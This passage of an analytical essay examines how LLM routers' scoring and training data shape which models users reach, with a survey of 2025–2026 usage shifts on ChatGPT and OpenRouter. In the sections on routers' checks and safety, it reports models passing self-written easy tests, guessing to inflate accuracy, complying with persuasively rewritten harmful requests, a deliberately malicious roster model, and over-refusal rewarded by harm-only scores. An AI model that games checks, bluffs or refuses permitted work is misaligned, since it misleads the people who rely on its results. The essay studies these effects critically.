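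A router called Zooter depends on a judge even more heavily. Moslem and Kelleher explain that all its labels come from QwenRM, a reward model, which is a program that scores answers, normally to train language models. Zooter learns how likely each model is to give the answer that QwenRM would score highest. If QwenRM overrated one style of answer, Zooter would send more queries to models with that style and would look accurate in any test scored by QwenRM. The survey reports no measurements of such bias, so this risk is inferred from the design.

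There is better evidence that the choice of judge changes labels. In *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), two models used to decide whether a reply was a refusal disagreed on 11% of the first replies that both had labelled, even though that question is much simpler than which of two essays is better. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) used harm labels from two judge models and counted an answer as harmful if either judge did. This catches harmful answers that only one judge flags, but it also keeps both judges' false alarms.

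In *RouteLLM*-style comparisons, the judge decides only which answer is better, but an operator can also give a judge explicit criteria that reward other traits. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes brevity and politeness among the criteria for judging replies to dangerous requests. A router trained on that judge's verdicts would favour models that reply briefly and politely to such requests.

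Zhang and colleagues propose a correction for biased labels that could remove some favouritism without anyone having to identify its cause, whether length, tone or a familiar style. The correction is specific to a pair of models, so an operator who replaced one of them with a wordier or more flattering model would need new expert marks to find out how the bias had changed.

### Passing the check without doing the task

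Automatic checks don't depend on taste, but a model can do well on them without doing what the user wanted. This can happen in a code-writing cascade by Chen and colleagues (2025). As Moslem and Kelleher describe it, each model writes several solutions and tests for them. The cascade scores each solution by how many of that model's own tests it passes, and calls a larger model if the best score is too low.

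This works without an answer key or a separate judge, but it favors models that write easy tests. Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the average of a list, and two models write the same code, which crashes when the list is empty. One model tests only ordinary lists, so its code passes every test and goes to the user. The other also tests an empty list, so its code fails and the cascade sends the query to a larger model. The researchers set the passing score using problems with known solutions, which limits how often bad code gets through overall but doesn't remove the advantage of writing easy tests.

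A cascade that relies on a model's stated confidence has a similar weakness, because an overconfident model answers queries that should go to the next model. The survey reports that models' stated confidence matched correctness poorly. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity did better.

Even scoring against an answer key can reward bluffing. Nahar and colleagues cite research suggesting that accuracy tests encourage models to guess, because "I don't know" earns nothing. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60% of a set of multiple-choice questions with four options. One says it doesn't know the rest and scores 60%. The other guesses, gets a quarter of the remaining 40% right and scores 70%. A router trained on these results would send both known and unknown questions to the model that guesses. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer would cancel the expected gain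 from guessing and leave both models at 60%.

Marking down wrong answers has a drawback if it makes models too cautious. Nahar and colleagues mention a test of factual questions in which one version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of invented answers on the questions it attempted, but refused 57% of the questions that had an answer. An operator therefore has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, because a plain accuracy score treats them as equally bad.

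### How a small bias becomes a large shift

A router can turn a slight preference into nearly all the traffic, because it usually sends each query to the model with the highest score. Suppose two models are equally correct and cost the same, but voters like one model's style a little more. Researchers often express such an advantage in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. An advantage of 0.3 means odds of e^0.3, or 1.35 wins for each loss, so the better-liked model wins

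1 / (1 + e^−0.3) = 57%

of comparisons. Among 100 voters, 43 would prefer the other model. A router that divided queries in proportion to these odds would send the better-liked model 57% of them. A router that always picks the likelier winner sends it 100%. It would do the same if the advantage were only 0.01 and the win rate 50.25%.

In practice, a router might forecast that one model is better at some queries and the other at the rest, which makes the shift smaller. Suppose the forecast difference between the two models, before accounting for style, follows a bell curve centred on zero, and style adds 0.3 in favour of one model on every query. The next table shows how many queries that model receives.

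| Standard deviation of the forecast difference (log-odds) | Share of queries sent to the better-liked model |
|---|---|
| 3 | 54% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% |

The effect of a style bias depends on how much the router's forecasts vary, even if the models' true strengths vary more. The tests described earlier showed that many current routers barely distinguish between queries of the same type. A style bias would therefore have the most influence on the routers that are worst at predicting quality.

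The overspending that Lai and colleagues found is a similar effect, but there general reputation, rather than style, decided almost every tie between equally good models.

A style bias can also outweigh a difference in price. If a router uses the win rate as its quality score, the better-liked model scores 0.57 and the other 0.43, a gap of about 0.15. At λ = 2.5 per dollar, the router would choose the better-liked model even if it cost up to $0.06 more per query, with no gain in correctness. A larger price difference could cancel the bias. Operators can limit the effect by treating scores within a small margin as ties and splitting those queries between the models at random, though the margin would also hide small differences in real quality.

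### Whether a refusal counts as a loss

A model that refuses a request usually loses a comparison with one that answers it. Kireyev cites a study by Pasch (2025) of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, the source of RouteLLM's main training data. Models won 36% of ordinary comparisons but only 8% of those in which they refused on ethical grounds. Pasch did not adjust for differences between refused and answered requests, so refusal may not explain the whole gap.

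Kireyev looked for a causal effect of refusals in people's behaviour instead of their votes. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. He used this variation as a natural experiment in two large collections of real conversations, including only requests that a moderation tool had flagged as at least slightly risky. He compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer.

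In 7 of the 13 model-dataset combinations with precise enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six combinations showed no clear effect. For GPT-4.1 mini, the estimate was close to zero and quite precise, so users of a fairly recent model may hardly mind refusals. Kireyev assumes that nothing else about the requests explains both the refusals and the users' reactions, but he tested how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the results.

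The only large positive estimate was for GPT-3.5, whose users appeared to send more messages after a refusal, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Kireyev attributes the apparent increase to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request. A router that rewarded continued conversation would count those retries in GPT-3.5's favour, whereas the router by Bae and colleagues would count them against it because it treats a repeated query as a complaint.

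Models differ widely in how often they refuse. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) tested 166 requests of kinds that leading models usually decline. Higher scores meant fewer refusals, except in three categories, including self-harm, where refusals earned credit. Hermes 4 scored 57 in its reasoning mode and Grok 4 scored 51, while GPT-5 scored 11 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored 5. Hermes 4's developers designed the test and used it to present their model's willingness to comply as a strength, but a router trained on votes would still learn differences this large.

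The effect of refusals on a cautious model's share depends on how finely the router divides queries. Suppose sensitive requests make up 5% of traffic, and two models are identical except that one refuses half of those requests. Suppose also that each model wins comparisons at Pasch's rates, 36% when it answers and 8% when it refuses.

| Type of request | Fraction of requests | Win rate, willing model | Win rate, cautious model |
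|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 5% | 36% | 22% |
| Everything else | 95% | 36% | 36% |
| All requests | 100% | 36% | 35.3% |

A router that forecasts by topic would send every sensitive request to the willing model, including those the cautious model would have answered. The models would still tie on everything else, so caution would affect at most 5% of requests. A router that relies on overall win rates would send every request to the willing model because of its 0.7-point lead, even routine programming queries that neither model would refuse. This less precise router would therefore divert far more requests from the cautious model.

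Whether a refusal counts as a loss depends on how responses are labelled. A refusal is wrong when graded against an answer key, but the criteria in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reward a clear refusal of a dangerous request, with a brief reason and perhaps a safe alternative, and penalise any usable harmful instructions. A cautious model would win comparisons judged this way, and a router trained on them would favour it for dangerous requests if the router could distinguish those from harmless requests that sound alarming.

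### Harmful requests that go to the weaker model

Routers can also reduce safety by accident, when the weak model is both cheaper and more willing to help with harmful requests. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested for this in three of RouteLLM's routers and two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock. Their benchmark, DSC ("diverse, simple and categorized"), contains easy mathematics, programming and translation tasks, ordinary requests, messages with personal information, and 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection.

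| Router | Simple programming tasks sent to the strong model | Harmful requests sent to the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorization | 100% | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 100% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, language model | 92% | 48% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30% | 10% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 32% | 69% |

The first two RouteLLM routers sent every simple programming task to the strong model, though the weak one could have done it just as well, and sent almost all harmful requests to the weak one. For the safety test, Kassem and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Mistral 7B, a small open model. Mistral complied with every harmful request. GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded ones but complied with 60% after the researchers rewrote them with persuasive arguments. If the matrix factorization router sends 4% of the plainly worded harmful requests to GPT-4o, Mistral answers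 the rest, so about 96% get a harmful answer. That share would be zero if GPT-4o handled every request and half if the router chose at random.

The researchers conclude that these routers rely on a query's category instead of its difficulty. When they added mathematical or programming words to writing, science and role-play requests that had been going to the weak model, about 98% of the requests switched to the strong model. Harmful requests could presumably also move between models for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are.

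It is less clear why the routers sent harmful requests to the weak model. Kassem and colleagues suspect the training data, since 45 of the 48 harmful requests that went to the weak model closely resembled examples in it. But they are inconsistent about what those examples taught the router. They link the examples to the weak model in one passage and describe similar data as mostly favouring the strong model in another. Refusals could be the cause. If strong models declined such requests on Chatbot Arena and voters preferred whichever model complied, the router would learn that weak models win on harmful requests. That would fit Pasch's result, but Kassem and colleagues did not test it.

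The results also depend on the pair of models, because a weak model is not always unsafe. Bedrock's Anthropic router sent 90% of harmful requests to Claude 3 Haiku, which may have refused them, but the researchers report compliance rates only for Mistral and GPT-4o. All the models are now old, but training a router to save money on easy queries still doesn't teach it to treat dangerous requests as hard, since a request like "Write a threatening letter" is easy for almost any model that doesn't refuse it.

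### Writing safety, privacy and fairness into the score

Operators can respond by adding what they care about to the score. For safety, a router could choose the model with the highest value of

predicted quality − λ × predicted cost − μ × predicted probability of harm,

where μ (mu) is the amount of quality the operator would give up to avoid a harmful answer. Take the earlier models, with predicted qualities of 0.90 at $0.020 and 0.86 at $0.004. At λ = 3 the cheap model wins by 0.848 to 0.840. Suppose that on a risky request it has a 30% chance of a harmful answer and the strong model has a 2% chance. With μ at 0.1, the scores become 0.818 and 0.838, so the strong model gets the request. On ordinary requests, where neither model is likely to do harm, the cheap one still wins.

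Bhatti and Vaddina studied routers that use only the harm term and send each request to the model with the lowest predicted harm. Their data recorded how 44 models responded to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They trained the router on some categories and tested it on the others, because a safety router will receive kinds of requests its operator did not foresee. The router's choices led to harmful answers on 8.2% of the test requests, compared with 11.3% for always using the model that was safest on the training categories.

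The safety term helped, but the router often added little. When it had fewer models to choose from, it usually just sent every request to the model the operator would have picked without a router. It did better when the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, beating even a single model chosen with hindsight. Testing on familiar kinds of harm can therefore overstate how useful a safety router will be against new ones.

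A score that penalizes harmful answers can also reward unnecessary refusals. On a set of 250 safe requests, many of which resemble dangerous ones, Bhatti and Vaddina found that the safest of the 44 models refused 1.62 times as often as the median model. If a score counts only harm, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. To avoid this, an operator has to count unnecessary refusals as failures too, and decide how many of them to accept to avoid one harmful answer.

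Privacy works better as a filter than as a penalty, as with the data-retention rules described earlier. A router could also detect personal information and send those queries only to models on the company's own computers. Without such a rule, nothing makes the router treat private messages differently. On 200 real messages that contained personal details, such as medical or financial information, Kassem and colleagues found that routing was fairly even between the strong and weak models, with slightly more going to the strong one. They saw no cause for concern in this, but it also shows that the router was not protecting the messages. Arch-Router, described in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, would let an operator write such a rule in plain words. The operator describes each kind of task and names a model for it, and can change the descriptions without retraining the router.

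A router could account for fairness by requiring answers to reach a minimum standard in each language or dialect, instead of maximising average quality. Elbakoury and colleagues suggest a similar minimum for each medically important kind of query. Suppose a cheap model is right 95% of the time in English and 70% of the time in Swahili, and 2% of queries are in Swahili. Its average is 94.5%, so a router with an overall target of 94% would use it for every query. With a minimum of 90% for each language, the router would send the Swahili queries to a better model, if the roster contains one.

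Some protections are separate from the routing score. Yang and colleagues (2026) added a deliberately malicious model to a roster and found that overall performance fell. They recovered most of the loss by adding a supervisor model that screened the others and could disable suspicious ones. This protects users from a model that scores well but behaves badly in ways the score does not measure.

All these methods require the operator to name a trait and measure it. They can handle harmful answers or data retention because tests and rules exist for these. A trait that nobody has thought to measure, such as a habit of agreeing with the user, would still affect the score through votes or judge verdicts.

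### How far researchers have measured the values users meet

Kassem and colleagues come closest to measuring how a router affects the dispositions users encounter. They recorded where harmful requests went and how often each model complied, and showed that a router can make compliance much more common than if the strong model handled everything. Bhatti and Vaddina used recorded replies to do a similar analysis of harmful answers. Both studies used benchmarks rather than live traffic, and neither measured flattery, political leaning, or willingness to contradict a user.

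The usual tests of routers don't cover these traits either. The measures that Moslem and Kelleher list in their survey are task performance, how often a router picks the best model, win rates, delay, cost, energy use and carbon emissions. More flattering answers might raise a win rate, but the win rate would not show that flattery was the reason.

Researchers could make this comparison with existing methods. They would send the same queries through a router and through a random mix of two models at the same cost, then have people rate the replies for flattery or deference, comparing only replies that were equally correct. Wang and colleagues already did the expensive part when they recorded the choices of six commercial routers and ran the chosen models on 800 queries. They scored the answers for correctness and cost.

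## How far has routing changed which models get run?

A router has clearly changed which models run inside ChatGPT, where OpenAI controls both the router and the models it can choose from. Usage on OpenRouter has shifted much further, from closed American models towards cheap Chinese ones. But OpenRouter's own routers handled less than 1% of its tokens in June 2026, so almost all of that shift came from developers, or their own software, naming a specific model.

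### ChatGPT's router and the use of reasoning models

OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes GPT-5 as a group of models, some fast and cheap and others slower and stronger, with a router choosing among them. The router replaced a menu of models that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called a "very confusing mess". It mainly decided whether to use a reasoning model, which can take several minutes to answer.

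Soon after GPT-5 launched, Altman said the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The router mattered because it chose for people who would never have selected a model themselves.

These are the company's own figures, and they don't isolate the router's effect. OpenAI introduced new models on the same day and raised usage limits soon afterwards, and either change could have increased the use of reasoning. The percentages may also overstate the reasoning models' share of queries. If they count people, someone who gets one reasoned answer among twenty ordinary ones counts as much as someone who gets only reasoned answers.

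### Why OpenAI withdrew the router from free users

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed ChatGPT's router for free users and for subscribers to Go, a $5 plan available in some regions. After that, ChatGPT sent their queries to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected the Thinking model from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

A single unnamed source told WIRED, which first reported the change, that the router had reduced the number of daily active users because people didn't want to wait for reasoning models. Daily active users are one of OpenAI's main measures of success. If the source is right, faster answers helped ChatGPT keep daily users, even if the router's own score didn't penalize delay. Someone who waits three minutes for a correct answer may be less likely to return the next day than someone who gets a slightly worse answer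 at once. OpenAI had also added an "Answer now" button that cuts a model's reasoning short, which suggests it knew that many people disliked waiting.

Serving cost is another plausible reason, since free users pay nothing and The Decoder points out that OpenAI was already losing money quickly. If a reasoned answer costs ten times as much to produce as a fast one, an increase in reasoned answers from 1% to 7% of queries raises the average cost per query by about 50%, from 1.09 to 1.63 times the cost of a fast answer.

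OpenAI gave a different explanation, telling WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, according to user feedback, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes OpenAI's stated reason in the release note, "to maximize choice".

Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, but that doesn't show whether speed or cost mattered more. Their fees help pay for reasoning, but they may also have harder questions and more patience. Users who prefer standard chat may mostly want speed. OpenAI could separate the two by giving randomly chosen users the same answers after different delays and counting how many came back, but neither outlet reports such a test.

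The change probably moved most of these users to the default model rather than giving them a choice they would use. Under 1% of free users had chosen reasoning models before the router arrived, though the models and usage limits were different then. Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI was almost certainly counting on many people not to notice which model they were using.

### GPT-4o and users in distress

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it also took GPT-4o away from people who had been choosing it. Goldman reports that some had treated their favourite model as a therapist, a friend or a romantic partner. Others resented losing control over which model answered, and a few suspected OpenAI of deliberately misleading them. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for some paying users, fixed faults in the router and promised further updates.

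The protest suggests that people had used GPT-4o partly for its manner. Gizmodo recalls complaints that GPT-5 had less "personality". A trait like that could keep an older model in use while people could choose for themselves, but once OpenAI took GPT-4o out of the product, people who still preferred it could no longer use it there. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman that routing allows companies to keep older models in service, for example to answer questions about facts that don't change. In this case, however, OpenAI removed an older model from the product when it launched a router.

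It is unclear how many people missed GPT-4o, and the complaints had other causes too. The router was faulty at first, and developers reported worse results. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, thought the main disappointment was that GPT-5 wasn't noticeably better than GPT-4.

The router could also pass a conversation to a reasoning model, which OpenAI had found responded better when users showed signs of psychological distress. OpenAI ended this for free and Go users in December 2025, citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better results on safety benchmarks. But to show that distressed users lost nothing, OpenAI would need evidence that Instant responds at least as well as the reasoning model that used to take over, not just better than earlier Instant models.

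OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026) describes Instant as "ChatGPT's most-used model". The update aimed to improve tone, relevance and conversational flow and to remove needless caveats, which OpenAI says benchmarks don't always capture. Under the arrangement OpenAI introduced in December, free users reach a reasoning model only by asking for one, so the default probably determines more of ChatGPT's usage than the router does. OpenAI has since released newer models and may have changed its defaults again.

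### What people chose on OpenRouter in 2025

ChatGPT's router divided queries among OpenAI's own models, so it could not move usage to a competitor. OpenRouter's records cover models from competing developers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so the company was partly studying itself. They had the model, time, cost and token counts for billions of requests, but not the text. To find out what people used models for, they relied on a Google classifier that OpenRouter runs on about 0.25% of prompts and answers. The classifier processes at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt.

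The paper describes each request as running on a "user-selected model". Its findings are therefore mainly about models that users chose directly, although a developer's own software may have made some of the selections.

Open models reached about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Chinese open models grew from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. Over the year, Chinese open models averaged 13.0% of tokens, other open models 13.7%, and closed models about 70%.

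More than half of the tokens that open models processed were for role-play, such as interactive stories and conversations with invented characters. Closed models' share of role-play fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by the end of the study. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people prefer open models for role-play because these models have fewer content filters and are easier to customise. If so, users who choose models directly can favour those that refuse fewer requests, just as a router can. But the researchers did not compare refusal rates, and open models were also much cheaper, so their explanation remains a guess.

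Some early users of a model stay with it for a long time. The researchers grouped users by the month they started using a model, then counted how many were still active in later months. About 40% of those who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it in the fifth month, a much higher share than among people who started later. The researchers argue that a new model is occasionally the first to do some valuable job, and that its users then build their software around it and have little reason to switch. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, which in their view never had this advantage, kept few users from any starting month.

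A simpler possible explanation for the pattern is that people who try a model as soon as it comes out tend to be heavier users. The researchers did not have the text of the requests, so they could not check whether these users had a job that no earlier model could do. Some DeepSeek users also left and later came back, which fits a market where people try the alternatives for themselves.

Old model versions also stay in use. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open models, found that a few model families received most of the requests in its sample and that old and new versions ran side by side. The paper suggests that customers' existing software influences which version they use, but notes that a single snapshot can't establish this. In OpenRouter's rankings for the week to 6 September 2026, the April version of DeepSeek V4 Flash still processed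 5.19 trillion tokens, compared with 12.4 trillion for the July version. Many developers had evidently left the old name in their code.

### The rise of Chinese models in 2026

OpenRouter's weekly volume grew more than twentyfold in a year, from about 4.9 trillion tokens in the week of 8 September 2025 to about 115 trillion in the week to 6 September 2026, according to a count by 一色, who edits the Japanese technology site Deep Insider. Weekly volume was about 25 trillion in May 2026 and 58 trillion in late July. Much of the growth probably comes from agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly as they work through a job. Borri and colleagues found that requests in which a model used an external tool accounted for almost no tokens in 2024 and about half of them by April 2026.

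Chinese models' share also rose quickly, but the published figures count different things. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports CNBC's numbers for Chinese models. *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, from the French business site JDN, tracks Chinese models over twelve months. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) counts closed models from the four leading American developers, and *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* compares open with closed models among the ten largest developers.

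| Period | Models counted | Share of usage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to November 2025 | Chinese open models | 13% on average | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| 2025 | Chinese models | 11% on average | The Decoder |
| Week of 19 January 2026 | Closed models, four American developers | 62% | *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* |
| From 8 February 2026 | Chinese models | Over 30% every week, at most 46% | The Decoder |
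| March 2026 | Open models, ten largest developers | 40% | *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* |
| Mid-June 2026 | Open models, ten largest developers | 60% | *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* |
| July 2026 | Chinese models | Nearly two thirds | JDN |
| Week of 20 July 2026 | Closed models, four American developers | 23% | *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* |

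The figures differ mostly because they cover different dates. The 46% figure covers the first months of 2026, before DeepSeek V4 had taken full effect, while the two-thirds figure is for July. If Chinese models had two thirds of usage that month and the four American developers had 23%, roughly a tenth was left for everyone else. The two averages for 2025 differ only slightly, probably because they cover different periods and were calculated differently. Open models and Chinese models are also separate categories, since Nvidia and OpenAI publish open models too.

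The American developers lost share even though their usage grew. Between the January and July weeks in the table, the four American companies' tokens rose from 4.61 to 13.19 trillion, while those of all other models rose from 2.88 to 44.81 trillion. Most of the change therefore came from new traffic. If most of that traffic came from agents doing cheap, repetitive work, American models could have lost share because the mix of queries changed, without becoming less popular for any particular task. None of these counts controls for the type of task, so they can't rule this out.

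Some customers switched to cheaper Chinese models. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions of dollars. Justin Summerville, who works at OpenRouter, says Chinese open models are priced 60–90% below American ones. JDN attributes the shift to a series of new releases that came close to American quality at a much lower price. By its calculation, free Chinese models accounted for only about 10% of traffic, so free access explains only part of the shift.

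Free offers can still lift a model up the rankings quickly. In late August 2026, according to reports that 一色 cites, a free model called Ox Alpha, from an unnamed developer, took first place with 17.5 trillion tokens in a week, days after its release. No model of that name was in the top ten for the week to 6 September. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for that week listed Tencent's Hy4 preview first, with 14.7 trillion tokens, almost five times its total for the previous week. Usage of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 had fallen by 74%. Eight of the top ten models were Chinese, and together those eight processed about half of all OpenRouter's tokens.

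The leading developers change often too. xAI came first for three months from September 2025, helped by a period of offering its models for free, then dropped out of the top five. DeepSeek fell to seventh in March 2026 but led from June with 18–24% of volume. Google, by contrast, stayed in the top five every month JDN examined.

The change is smaller in spending than in tokens, because the models that gained share are much cheaper than those that lost it. Spending per token also varies widely among closed models. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that on 26 August customers spent $3.26 million on 1.28 trillion tokens served by OpenAI, and $1.73 million on 259 billion tokens served by Amazon's Claude platform, which is about 2.6 times as much per token.

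### How much usage responds to price

If price explains the shift, usage should respond strongly when a price changes. Economists measure this with price elasticity, the percentage by which usage rises for each 1% cut in price. Published estimates of it conflict.

Aubakirova and colleagues plotted models by price and usage and found an almost flat line. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more usage, an elasticity of about 0.06. But their plot compares different models, and expensive models are usually better. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, cost about $1.94 per million tokens and had almost 8,000 times the usage of IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro, which cost less than 4 cents. Differences in quality hide much of the effect of price, so the plot is weak evidence of what would happen if one developer cut the price of one model.

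Demirer and colleagues report preliminary short-run price elasticities just above one, which they take to mean that price cuts won't increase total spending by much. If a model sells 100 units at $1 each and its developer cuts the price by 10%, usage would rise to about 112 units and revenue to about $101 with an elasticity of 1.1. With an elasticity of 0.06, usage would rise to 100.6 units and revenue would fall to about $91.

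Routers that compare prices could respond far more strongly than this. In the earlier example of the cost-quality rule, a 5% price rise moved every summary away from the strong model and cut its share of requests from 40% to 10%, an elasticity of 15. Demand across a whole market would shift more smoothly, because operators set different penalties for cost. Even so, an elasticity near one is more consistent with people occasionally reviewing their choice of model than with software comparing prices for every query. This evidence is indirect, however, and predates the rapid growth of 2026.

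As prices fell, firms spent some of their savings on stronger models. In a later version of their study, Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a given level of intelligence had fallen roughly a thousandfold. According to a passage from that version quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. On this evidence, buyers who choose models directly consider general quality as well as price.

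### How much of the shift did routers decide?

The most useful figures come from a June 2026 OpenRouter post, reproduced in traeai's *OpenRouter Pareto Router and Auto Router* (2026). The Auto Router was processing 12 billion tokens a day, and the Pareto Router, which picks a coding model to match the intelligence and cost that a customer sets, was processing almost 1 billion. OpenRouter processed about 25 trillion tokens a week in May, or 3.6 trillion a day, so the two routers handled about 0.36% of its tokens. Their share of requests could have been higher if people sent them mostly short queries, but even if those queries were a tenth as long as the rest, it would have been only about 3.5%.

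The routers are too small to have caused the change in market shares. The four American developers' share of tokens fell by 39 points between January and July 2026. Even if the two routers had sent every query to those developers in January and none in July, that would account for less than half a point of the fall.

The June figure predates popularity routing and the current Auto Router, which may have attracted more customers. When OpenRouter introduced popularity routing that August, it said thousands of people had tested it, compared with millions of developers on the platform. The router would have had to grow many times faster than OpenRouter itself to decide a large part of the platform's traffic by then.

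Use of other companies' routers is harder to measure. When a company's own router picks a model and requests it from OpenRouter by name, OpenRouter records the model as the user's choice. Sacra argues that developers increasingly give easier tasks to cheap open models, and that this is making routing a standard feature of coding tools, data platforms and expense-management software. Borri and colleagues note that the falling price of an agent's tokens is consistent with better routing to cheap models, but also with more prompt caching. Neither source measures how many queries these routers handle.

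The available evidence suggests routers handled a minority of queries, at least until the end of 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that more firms were using several models but most still did the bulk of their work with one, which they interpret as experimentation. Borri and colleagues found that the average account had used more than five models, but an account could reach that total by trying new releases over two years, without a router dividing the work.

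OpenRouter could answer this better from its logs. An account that alternates between models depending on each query's length or topic is probably using a router, while one that moves everything to another model on a single day, as Lindy did, has chosen a new model directly. Such a move by a large customer could be very visible in the totals. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) describes OpenRouter, then a much smaller service, as dominated by a few models and a few apps. One developer who changes the model name in a popular app could therefore shift more usage than the Auto Router did.

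OpenRouter's choice of provider may also have indirectly affected which models get run. By default the company favours cheap providers, which lowers the price customers pay for an open model with many hosts and could persuade more people to choose it. This effect might be larger than the Auto Router's, because most requests go through provider selection, but the published price estimates don't isolate it.

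### How little of the market OpenRouter covers

Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handled about 2% of the world's AI tokens in May 2026. It processed around 100 trillion tokens a month, while Google alone reported 3.2 quadrillion. OpenRouter's share may have grown since then, because its volume more than quadrupled by early September. For late 2025, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) put OpenRouter at just over 1 trillion tokens a day and OpenAI's developer service, excluding ChatGPT, at about 8.6 trillion.

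OpenRouter's customers aren't typical. They include many software developers, and more than 80% of tokens in 2025 were in English. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or through a cloud service, and that usage doesn't appear in OpenRouter's records. JDN suspects this is why OpenAI never ranked first there. The records also omit small open models that people run on their own computers. OpenRouter warns that its rankings measure adoption rather than quality and don't describe the whole market.

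These gaps make OpenRouter a poor guide to the worldwide share of Chinese models. If OpenRouter handles 2% of all tokens and Chinese models process two thirds of those, that usage is only about 1.3% of the world total. Chinese models' actual share must be higher, since people in China and elsewhere also use them directly, but we can't tell how much higher from OpenRouter's data.

People on the platform probably change models more readily than people elsewhere, because one of its main attractions is that a developer can switch by editing a single name. A company with a direct contract, software built for one provider's models and an approved list of suppliers would find it harder to switch. Most of ChatGPT's free users use whatever model OpenAI makes the default, so one decision by OpenAI in December 2025 changed the model for hundreds of millions of people.

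## When does a shift in usage count as selection on model traits?

A shift in usage changes how often people get answers from a cautious, talkative or flattering model. It counts as natural selection, in the biological sense, only if the models that gain usage also influence what later models are like. Routers and customers choose among existing models, but developers make most of the decisions that shape later ones.

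### Lewontin's three conditions

Biologists often test for natural selection with three conditions that Richard Lewontin published in 1970. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, set them out roughly as follows:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in their bodies or behaviour.
- Differential propagation: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
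- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The conditions don't mention genes, so researchers have also applied them to languages, customs and computer programs.

Models on a router's roster differ widely in traits such as how often they refuse, so they easily meet the condition of variation. Boudry and Friederich point out that variation in AI may come in large leaps that engineers design, whereas biological variation mostly comes in small random steps, but Lewontin's conditions allow either.

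Whether routed usage meets the other two conditions depends on what counts as offspring. Suppose running copies count. When a model receives more queries, its providers run it on more machines, and each extra copy has the same weights and so the same traits. Popular models then propagate faster than unpopular ones, with perfect heredity. But no copy differs from its original, so routing alone can't produce a trait that no model on the roster already has. Boudry and Friederich call this a marginal case of natural selection and give the example of computer viruses, most of which multiply without mutating.

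If successor models count as offspring instead, there is plenty of new variation, but it is only loosely linked to usage. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it. As Boudry and Friederich note, GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models and copying itself. Developers can build several successors to an unpopular model and none to one that led the rankings for months.

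Successors may well resemble their predecessors, because developers reuse training data and methods. OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b both refused often on the refusal test in the Hermes 4 report. This is consistent with models from the same developer sharing traits, but OpenAI released the two in the same month, so neither is the other's successor. To measure heredity, a researcher would have to give the same test to several generations of models from many developers.

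Boudry and Friederich also borrow from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. One of his measures is how much an individual's success depends on its own characteristics. By this measure, shifts in usage are often only weakly Darwinian, because free offers, routing by popularity and the operator's choice of which models to include can all change a model's usage regardless of how it behaves.

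### What could carry a trait into the next model

Usage can influence later models indirectly, through money, data, imitation, published text and decisions about which models to withdraw. In each case a developer can pass a trait on, drop it or reverse it.

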